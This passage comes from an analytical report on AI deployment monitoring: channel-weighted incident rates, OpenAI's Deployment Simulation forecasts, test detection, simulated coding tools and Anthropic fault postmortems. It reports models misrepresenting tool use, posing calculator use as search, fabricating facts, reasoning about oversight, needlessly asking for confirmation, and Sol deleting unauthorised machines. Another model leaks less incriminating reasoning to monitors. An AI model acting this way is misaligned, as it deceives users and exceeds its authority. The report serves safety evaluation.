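where *w*_k is channel *k*'s share of the traffic, *r*_k is its incident rate, and the shares add up to 1. In an invented example, 95% of the traffic comes through an app with 10 incidents per 100,000 exchanges, and 5% comes through an API with 100. The pooled rate is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5.

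The pooled rate of 14.5 is close to the app's rate of 10, so readers can't tell from it that the API's rate is ten times the app's. The API carries a twentieth of the traffic but produces about a third of the incidents (5 out of 14.5). If the API's rate doubled from 100 to 200, the pooled rate would rise only to 19.5.

The pooled rate can also change when neither channel's rate does. If the API grew to 10% of traffic at the same rates, the pooled rate would be 19, and the developer might wrongly conclude that its latest model was worse. If an update had also cut both rates by a tenth, to 9 and 90, the pooled rate would still be 17.1, so the update would appear to have done harm.

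Coding has been moving from Claude.ai to the API, and the mix of uses within a channel changes even from day to day. In the June 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use of its chat app and Cowork, an agent product, rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sample from one ordinary week in May would include little of this pre-deadline traffic, when a wrong answer about a deduction could do the most damage.

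The developer also needs to use the same unit for both channels. Suppose every reply in either channel has a 10 in 100,000 chance of causing an incident, independently of the others. If the developer counts single responses in the API but whole conversations of twelve replies in the app, the rate will be about 120 per 100,000 for the app and 10 per 100,000 for the API. The August 2025 samples had this mismatch, with conversations from Claude.ai and single responses from the API. It has little effect on a comparison of topics but would make a comparison of incident rates misleading.

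### Separating the users from the configuration

Separate rates for each channel still don't show whether the gap comes from the users or the configuration, and the remedy depends on the cause. Better filters would help if the API's safeguards are weak, but if its customers are riskier, the provider might need to vet them before they can open an account.

The developer can find out by sampling real prompts from each channel and running all of them under both configurations. This requires *resampling*, in which a model writes a new reply to an old prompt. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation also uses this technique. Suppose the results per 100,000 replies, again invented, are as follows.

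| | App configuration | API configuration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts from the app | 10 | 30 |
| Prompts from the API | 40 | 100 |

Ordinary monitoring would reveal only the 10 and the 100, because only those combinations occur in live traffic. The gap between them is 90, and the other two numbers help explain it.

Switching from the app configuration to the API configuration first, while keeping the app prompts, raises the rate from 10 to 30, so configuration accounts for 20 points of the increase. Switching to API prompts then raises the rate from 30 to 100, so the prompts account for 70. On this calculation, most of the increase comes from the users.

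If the prompts are changed first, the rate rises from 10 to 40, so 30 of the increase is attributed to the prompts. Changing the configuration then raises the rate from 40 to 100, so 60 is attributed to the configuration. In this order, the configuration appears to be the main problem, even though the four numbers are the same.

Both calculations are correct. The API configuration adds 20 incidents to app prompts but 60 to API prompts, because weaker safeguards matter more when requests are riskier. The extra 40 incidents occur only when API prompts are combined with the API configuration, and each calculation attributes them to the factor it changes second. Averaging the two calculations gives 40 incidents for configuration and 50 for prompts. This is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't correspond to any change the developer could make.

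The most useful comparison depends on the developer's decision. Applying the app's safeguards to the API would cut the rate for API prompts from 100 to 40 incidents per 100,000 replies. If app users moved to the API, the rate for their prompts would rise from 10 to 30. The API configuration has a similar proportional effect on both groups, multiplying the rate by 3 for app prompts and by 2.5 for API prompts.

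Such a test would need a very large sample to measure rare incidents. Even with 100,000 replies in each of the four cells, the developer would expect only ten incidents in the cell with the lowest rate, and chance could easily produce anything from about 4 to 17. The grader, the model that labels the replies, would also have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a thousand, it would add about 100 false incidents to every cell and hide most of the differences between them.

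It can also be hard to separate the prompt from the configuration. An API customer's system prompt is part of the configuration, but without it a request may make no sense. If the customer's instructions say "Rate each applicant from 1 to 5" and the user's message is just a CV, running the CV alone in the app configuration would test a different task. Tools pose a similar problem, because the developer would need to simulate the customer's database or code repository.

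Old prompts also don't reflect how users would react to new safeguards. After a refusal, a user might rephrase the request, give up or move to another provider. The figure of 60 incidents in the example therefore estimates how replies to existing prompts would change, and the number prevented in practice could be higher or lower.

It is unclear whether any developer has published a test of this kind with real prompts from both channels and all four combinations. Anthropic's harmlessness tests of Opus 5 covered part of this by running the same prompts in both channels, but did not compare prompts from the two channels' real users.

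Anthropic has also adjusted real traffic for differences in tasks when comparing countries. Appel and colleagues calculated how much automation each country would have if every task had its worldwide automation rate, then looked at the variation this didn't explain. The same calculation would work for comparing the app and the API. It would adjust for differences between task categories but not within them, so it would treat a charity and a fraudster the same if both wanted help with fundraising emails.

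The June 2026 edition comes closer to the full test. Anthropic compared chat and Cowork with Claude Code, and had a model rate how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code's average was 0.37 points higher. About a third of the gap came from differences in what people produced, such as more apps and fewer explanations in Claude Code. The rest came from people delegating more when they wanted the same kind of output. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, whereas the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

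The choice of model explains at most part of the gap. Opus, the more capable model, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Among conversations that used Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

The comparison is useful evidence about delegation, but Anthropic did not rerun any prompts, and autonomy isn't a measure of harm. Someone who opens a coding agent to write a blog post may have already decided to hand over the whole job, so part of the product's apparent effect may come from who chose it. Anthropic could check this by giving both products the same opening requests and comparing how many decisions Claude makes before it returns to the user.

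## OpenAI's Deployment Simulation: test sets built from live conversations

Rerunning old prompts can also help a developer predict how a new model will behave with its existing users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI has tried this with ChatGPT conversations, using a method called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Raymond and Carroll described a forerunner, "production evaluations", in a December 2025 post on OpenAI's alignment blog. The paper uses slightly refined versions of that post's categories of misalignment.

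### From an old conversation to a checked forecast

The five steps below are OpenAI's, illustrated with an invented user, Priya Nair, who is planning a new kitchen with ChatGPT. In her third message she asks, "What do the cabinets, worktop and fitting come to with 20% VAT?" GPT-5.2 answers, and the conversation continues for another hour.

OpenAI starts by sampling user messages at random. If it picks Priya's third message, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and discards GPT-5.2's answer and everything after it. The part it keeps is called a *prefix*.

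The unreleased candidate model then writes the next reply in a set-up that imitates the live product. It writes only one reply because Priya isn't there to respond. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't noticeably improve their estimates.

Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For example, the candidate might work out Priya's total by typing the sum into its web browser tool, while acting as though it had run a search. GPT-5.1 did this, and Williams and colleagues call it *calculator hacking*.

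In the fourth step, the researchers add any new misbehaviour to their list, fix the grader's instructions for each category, and run the graders on all the replies to count each kind of misbehaviour. If a grader flags 70 of 700,000 replies, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.

After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model. This shows whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast was. An ordinary refusal score can't be checked this way, because it doesn't predict a rate that anyone could later measure.

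### The excluded traffic

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories it tracked, eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or unsafe replies about self-harm, and nine concern misalignment, such as evaluation awareness or claiming to have finished a task that the model hasn't done.

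All the conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding product Codex, employees' conversations and Temporary Chats. It also left out all conversations with file attachments, because its software couldn't process them.

For readers interested in channels, these exclusions matter more than the accuracy figures. Of the four products the clinic manager in the opening example might have used, the study covers only the consumer app. It excludes the system prompts that API customers write for tutoring services or companion apps, and the work that companies do in Enterprise accounts. Some business conversations couldn't be replayed anyway, because the provider doesn't keep them.

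The sample may be unrepresentative even of the consumer app. People who use Temporary Chat or refuse to share their data plausibly ask about more sensitive things than other users. The study also leaves out attachments, so it can't show whether a model skims an uploaded 80-page lease and then claims to have read it. That would be misrepresenting its work, which is one of the 20 categories.

OpenAI applied the same exclusions when it checked the forecasts after release. Good agreement between forecast and outcome is therefore evidence about this part of ChatGPT, not about the API. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates best represent the filtered traffic.

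OpenAI now uses the method routinely, with similar gaps. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) excludes all multimodal conversations from its ChatGPT simulation and covers only Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. On a set of difficult prompts about gore, Sol avoided disallowed output 71% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5.5. The cheaper models, Terra and Luna, did so 60% and 59% of the time, but the card gives no estimate of how often they produce disallowed output in representative traffic.

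Like most of OpenAI's content tests, these estimates leave out filters, so the company expects lower rates in the finished product (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). A developer couldn't use such estimates to find out what happens when one channel has looser filters than another.

### How good the forecasts were

Each forecast comes from replaying the previous model's conversations, so four models give three forecasts. With 20 categories, that makes 60 predicted rates, which had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5×, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 6.7.

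A high correlation between forecast and real rates is easy to get, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others and a forecaster only needs to know which ones are common. For GPT-5.4, the published forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates. If OpenAI had assumed that nothing would change since GPT-5.2, the correlation would have been about 0.87.

The individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 are more informative. The table gives a selection, per 100,000 replies.

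| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

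The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. The rate tripled, so a developer who relied on the old figure would have greatly underestimated it. But the forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. It suggested that the problem had almost disappeared, when the rate had also tripled.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods, including the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts. For harmful-content categories whose real rate changed by at least 1.5×, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the Production Benchmarks.

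This count pools the three releases, and only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. Three of the six failures of the difficult prompts concern extremism, where the old and new models both had perfect scores and the researchers counted the tie as a wrong answer. Without extremism, the simulation is right in nine cases out of ten and the difficult prompts in seven. The simulation still looks better, and the older test's inability to detect changes in extremism is a real weakness, but the gap is much smaller than in the headline figures.

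The other comparison was with the previous model's real rates, and here the simulation did not win. The score was the average loss per reply. For a forecast *p*, with *K* flagged replies out of *N*, this is

loss = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

which is lower for better forecasts. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The result gives no support to the hypothesis that simulating a release beats assuming that nothing will change.

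The fabricated facts category decides this result. It is the most common of the 20 misbehaviours, and mistakes about common misbehaviours add more to the loss than mistakes about rare ones. Without it, the simulation would have had the lower average loss. OpenAI also finds this category hard to measure: the GPT-5.5 card suggests that removing personal details from conversations may cause false positives, and the GPT-5.6 card states that the grader is less precise for this category than for others. The result therefore depends heavily on one doubtful measurement, though dropping the category after seeing the result would be cheating.

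The simulation did better when rates changed a lot. Its forecasts were closer than the old rates to the real new rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer learns how much a category's rate changed only after release, but can see beforehand whether the forecast differs from the old rate. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least 1.5×, and five of them had the direction right. In the other three, harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking were forecast to fall but rose.

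OpenAI now compares two simulations, in which the old and new models answer the same conversation prefixes, so that errors affecting both cancel out. It used this method to predict that Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 (0.07% of replies, up from 0.05%) and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. OpenAI counted a change as significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, and did not correct for testing many categories, so some of the reported changes may be noise.

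### The amended preregistration

Williams and colleagues *preregistered* their study on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, by publicly recording their predictions and tests so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they filed new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

The team therefore made the revised forecasts without knowing the outcome, but after the model was already public. After seeing the outcome, the team found two mistakes. It had miscalculated the forecasts from difficult prompts, which made that method look worse than it was. It had also recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look less predictive. In the table, *p* is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation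 if it had no real advantage.

| Forecasts | Better than the previous model's rates | Better than difficult prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (*p* = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after release but blind | 12 of 20 (*p* = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006) |
| Corrected after seeing the outcome | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (*p* = 0.047) |

The forecasts OpenAI had before release don't clearly beat either alternative. The corrected comparison with difficult prompts has a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it shouldn't count as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the answers. They deserve credit for publishing all three rows, including two corrections that made their method look worse.

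### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users ask different things after the release, or because the simulation doesn't behave like the real product. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from both its own live conversations and GPT-5.2's.

Suppose the real rate of some misbehaviour is 40 per 100,000, and the simulation estimates 20 when it replays GPT-5.4's own conversations and 16 when it replays GPT-5.2's. The simulation is wrong by a factor of 2 even when the prefixes come from the right period, and using older prefixes adds a further factor of 1.25, for a total error of a factor of 2.5. The two errors can also partly cancel, if one raises the estimate and the other lowers it.

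In the real data, the largest errors came mostly from flaws in the simulation. If it had imitated the product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference in how the simulation's software and the live system generated replies, which they have since corrected. This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

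The choice of prefixes may still matter, because the comparison used two periods of ordinary ChatGPT traffic only a few months apart. It is related to the crossed test of prompts and configurations in the previous section, but both sets of prompts come from the same channel. Prefixes from ChatGPT could be a much worse guide to an API customer's product than GPT-5.2's prefixes were to GPT-5.4.

Even within ChatGPT, the median change in a misbehaviour's rate from week to week was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Some of the weekly change may come from OpenAI updating the system prompt while a model is in service. Williams and colleagues now think sampling only the most recent conversations would be better.

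The simulation looks more accurate in more recent checks. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was 1.2× for harmful content and 1.5× for misalignment, although several of the misalignment errors were too large to be noise. However, OpenAI had changed its software so much that it couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published before GPT-5.5's release. Checking forecasts after release is the main difference between this method and an ordinary test, and OpenAI skipped it for the next model. OpenAI says it will make these checks a priority.

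### Finding calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is the strongest evidence that the method can find an unexpected problem. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and is the only important new misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Their automated audit later found the behaviour in a simulated release of GPT-5.1. The prefixes came from conversations with GPT-5, so the new model showed the behaviour in response to ordinary messages that had not caused it before.

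A tester could also have found it with a simple conventional test, by giving the model a browser and some arithmetic and then checking the tool calls, but would have needed a reason to write that test. Replaying ordinary conversations gives the auditor cases like Priya's without anyone having to think of them.

This is one success with a fairly common behaviour, and the team already knew the answer when it searched. Williams and colleagues describe it as limited evidence. The GPT-5.6 card reports no calculator hacking in the simulation of Sol. That is reassuring, but less so than it would be for another category, because an earlier version of the simulation missed most of the same behaviour in GPT-5.4.

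### Could the model tell?

Real prefixes should also make it harder for a model to recognise a test. Evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, as OpenAI notes in separate research on how models reason about oversight.

Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave another copy of the model a finished transcript and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its reply, for statements that it was in an alignment test. They also looked for *metagaming*, any reasoning about the process that oversees the model.

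| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The simulation is far closer to real use than the conventional tests. The judge often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were typically trying out the model's abilities or getting help with schoolwork.

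The 26.8% figure is an average across transcripts from 15 sets of scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming. One set, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, supplied roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts, and the model mentioned being tested in 44% of these. In eight of the other sets it never did. Some of these tests are therefore very easy to recognise, but in a typical set the model mentioned being tested much less often than the average implies.

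Oddly, the simulation scored lower than real use on all three measures. One reply to the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models become suspicious when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and that this explains the difference when nothing simulates the tools. If so, the simulation has slightly too few of these disruptions.

In the experiment, GPT-5.2 also continued conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. Before a real release, the candidate would continue conversations containing an older model's replies, and it might detect that they don't sound like its own.

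### Coding agents and simulated tools

The ChatGPT study excluded Codex, but Williams and colleagues ran a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. They used GPT-5.4's traffic to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave as an internal coding agent.

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and many of them depend on things outside the conversation. If an employee asked GPT-5.4 in March to fix a failing program, the files have changed since. Giving the new model access to today's live systems would therefore produce different results, and it could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict, such as deleting the wrong database.

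OpenAI therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses. This simulator could see the original task and reuse the recorded result whenever the new model made the same call. It could also safely run commands in a copy of the code from the time of the conversation and consult a database of past tool calls and their results. It had read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time. The researchers had tuned the simulator's instructions over eight rounds against this kind of judge, so a different judge might detect the simulation more often. In a similar test with Sol, the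 simulated continuation was chosen 42% of the time.

Simulated tool results could be convincing but still wrong in ways that change the agent's behaviour. A better check is whether the simulation reproduces known rates of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that the simulated rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars".

Later monitoring also matched the simulation of Sol, which had predicted that Sol would take seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size in employees' real use. In one real case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their active processes and forcibly removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone.

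Codex customers who use different settings and instructions from OpenAI's employees could see a lower or higher rate. Employees commonly run the model at its highest reasoning settings, and OpenAI suspects that Sol's persistence at those settings partly explains the increase. It has also seen stronger effects when the system prompt emphasises persistence. OpenAI describes the internal results as an additional signal about internal risk and warns against using them as a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

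OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, which OpenAI's monitor for coding agents reads. Astra may well behave better, as other tests in the document suggest, but some of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour that has become harder to detect.

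### WildChat for outsiders

People outside OpenAI can't sample its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, the public collection that Anthropic's outside partners practised with. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) gathered its million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect the transcripts.

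The researchers had each new model write a final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent ChatGPT traffic. Using WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a misbehaviour gave the right answer 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprisingly good for conversations that are two or three years old.

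*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that WildChat prompts caused GPT-5.1 to use its browser as a calculator at a rate similar to its real-world rate, although nobody had seen the behaviour when the data set was made. But about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

The predictions were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools. They report errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. The exact multiple is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× across all misalignment categories. Still, old chats plausibly predict agents' behavior poorly.

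Outside testers usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When the grader had only tool calls and final replies, the average error for misalignment rose from 3.6× to 4.0×. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, since a confident-sounding reply may pass when the grader can't check it against the uncertainty in the chain of thought.

An outside tester would probably do worse than these results suggest. Sheahan and Carroll generated the replies with the same safety systems as the live product, but an outside tester would normally have to use the API. If the API lacks ChatGPT's system prompt and filters, the tester would be running consumer prompts on a configuration different from ChatGPT's.

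Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging the replies. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, a tool that uses invented scenarios to look for serious misalignment. For those models, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday behaviour may predict behaviour when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults, but they don't know which explanation is right. If the second is right, Petri's overall score is weaker evidence about rare, dangerous behaviour.

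### How rare a problem the audit can find

The study's preregistration included a rule for deciding how rare a new misbehaviour could be before the audit might miss it. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new types of misbehaviour and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, so each could have at most a 0.5% chance. The threshold is the smallest rate θ that satisfies

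Pr[Binomial(*N*, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.05 / 10.

With *N* = 700,000 turns, θ is about 0.00286%. At that rate, the sample would contain 20 cases on average. The average has to be well above ten because, if it were exactly ten, the sample would contain fewer than ten cases almost half the time by chance.

For other large samples of *N* turns, the threshold is roughly 20/*N*. If a tutoring app contributes 1% of the sample, or 7,000 turns, the threshold for a problem confined to that app is about 20/7,000, or 0.29% of its turns. This is a hundred times the threshold for the whole sample. Of the 20 misbehaviours that Williams and colleagues measured in GPT-5.4, only fabricated facts had a rate above 0.29%.

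As with Clio, the remedy is to sample the small channel separately, and the developer can do this without enlarging the total.

| How the 700,000 turns are divided | Threshold, main channel | Threshold, tutoring app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to traffic (693,000 and 7,000) | 0.0029% | 0.29% |
| 600,000 and 100,000 | 0.0033% | 0.020% |
| 350,000 each | 0.0057% | 0.0057% |

The middle option makes the audit about 14 times as sensitive in the tutoring app and only slightly less sensitive in the main channel. The developer can still calculate the overall rate by weighting each channel's result by its real share of traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest doing something similar for rare risks, by sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling. They don't apply the idea to channels, and OpenAI would have to start including API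 and Enterprise conversations before it could use the method there.

Counting a known misbehaviour takes fewer cases than discovering a new one. Sheahan and Carroll point out that 100,000 samples have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs 0.003% of the time. One case is enough if a grader already has instructions to look for that behaviour, but an audit for unfamiliar patterns may need several cases to reveal a new one.

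Ten cases are probably not always enough. OpenAI tested this with GPT-5.5 on the separate monitor it uses for employees' coding tasks, removing a category of misalignment from the monitor's instructions to see whether it would still recognise serious examples. The monitor rated 95% of them at least 2 on a severity scale from 0 to 4, but it rated fewer than half of them 3, and human reviewers mainly looked at cases rated 3 or 4. If the ChatGPT audit detected only half of the new cases and still needed to detect ten, its threshold would double to about 0.006%.

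### New tools

Sampling more old conversations, whether overall or from each channel, doesn't help with requests that nobody could have made. Suppose OpenAI gives ChatGPT a tool for paying bills. Last month's users didn't ask ChatGPT to pay their electricians, because it couldn't. OpenAI could make the tool available while the new model answers old prefixes, but hardly any of those prefixes would give the model a reason to use it.

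A forecast can be far off because the overall rate is again a weighted average, here of the rates for familiar requests and for requests that use the tool. Suppose familiar requests cause 10 incidents per 100,000 turns and payments cause 500. If 2% of turns involve payments, the overall rate is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 500 = 19.8 per 100,000. A perfect simulation of familiar requests would have predicted 10, about half the true rate, and would have missed all the incidents caused by payments.

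Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their results aren't evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. For a new tool, testers have to write prompts themselves or let a small group of people try it first. After release, OpenAI can also look for problems in how people respond. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to detect from these responses when a model has done something wrong. If the payment tool sometimes paid the electrician twice, angry messages might reveal the fault within days of launch, but the first users would already have lost their money.

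## Product changes that passed tests and failed in use

Users' complaints have exposed several faults that developers' own tests missed. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of six such faults in Claude, and OpenAI has done the same for one in ChatGPT. In each case, the company had changed a model already on sale or the software and servers around it.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the servers that run Claude. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made in spring 2026 to Claude Code, Cowork and the Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents. All six made Claude's answers worse, but neither account reports that Claude became more willing to help with anything harmful.

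| Fault | Period | Models | Reported extent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | No share given; cloud resellers unaffected |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August to 12 September 2025 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | No share given; cloud resellers unaffected |
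| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | No share given; most users kept the new default |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 3% drop in one evaluation |

### Faults in the servers

In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4 that could read up to a million tokens. From 5 August, some ordinary short requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent many more requests there, and the misrouted share reached 16% in one hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but it did not reach every channel until 18 September.

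Misrouting was much rarer at the cloud resellers. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, where a tester would have needed more than 250,000 requests on average to hit a wrong server once. By contrast, about 30% of Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so once a request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-ups would probably go there too. Some people therefore had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

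A small share of bad answers is very hard to detect in an average score. Suppose, to invent some figures, that Sonnet 4 answers 80% of a test's questions correctly on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go astray, the overall score falls by 0.16 percentage points. The number of questions a developer needs to detect a fall of *d* is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

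where *p* is the normal score, which the developer already knows precisely. The two constants give an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance threshold. For a fall of 0.16 points, *n* is 490,000. For the fall of 3.2 points in the worst hour it is about 1,200, and a test sent straight to the wrong servers would need only about 30.

Testing the shipped configuration would therefore have helped only if the test went through the live routing, and even then probably not before 29 August. Anthropic could have found this fault without real conversations, either by sending its own questions through the production system, which it now plans to do continuously, or by counting the short requests that reached the long-context servers.

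The misconfigured servers, which ran on Google's TPU chips, occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so an English question might get a reply with a Thai greeting in the middle. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Running such a check on enough replies before these servers took customers' requests would probably have caught the problem.

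The compiler fault was harder to find. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and draws one at random. Anthropic limits the draw to the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999, to avoid nonsense. Its models are too large for one TPU, so finding those tokens requires comparing candidates across many chips. In December 2024 Anthropic found that the most probable token was sometimes missing from the candidates, even when the model was set to choose it every time, and engineers added a workaround.

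In August 2025 Anthropic's engineers found the cause of the problem. Some steps in the comparison used more precise numbers than others, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable. The engineers corrected this and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another fault. The chips used a faster, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) and model configurations, it could return completely wrong results. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time, and even switching on debugging tools could change the outcome. Batch size normally depends on how busy the servers are, so a test under light load could easily have missed the fault. To catch it, Anthropic would have needed to test the shipped software under realistic load, though not necessarily with real users.

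It is unclear whether this fault began on 25 or 26 August. Anthropic gives both dates, while an earlier notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) gives the 26th. Anthropic rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), it added Opus 3 to the list of affected models only on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the same fault. It never reproduced the problem on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

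### Why diagnosis took weeks

Users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The early complaints also looked like normal variation in feedback. Even when complaints spiked on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load balancing change.

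Privacy controls slowed the work further. Anthropic restricts engineers' access to conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, which kept them from examining exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. The company doesn't estimate how many days it lost this way. Clio would probably not have helped much, since a summary of what a user wanted would leave out a stray Thai word in the reply. Users who pressed the thumbs-down button or typed the /bug command gave engineers actual examples to work from.

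The 2026 account does not mention privacy as an obstacle. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but complaints were again hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither staff use nor evaluations initially reproduced the problems. The three changes also reached different groups of users on different dates, so their combined effect looked like a general decline.

### Changes to Claude Code

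When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default reasoning effort to high. For some users, the model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Its internal evaluations had shown that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. InfoQ (2026) reports that these evaluations caught none of three issues, including this one, which is not quite accurate.

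Anthropic had measured the loss but misjudged how much users would mind it. More testing of the shipped configuration would not have corrected this misjudgment, because how much users minded depended on what they preferred in their own work. Anthropic restored the old default after nearly five weeks of complaints.

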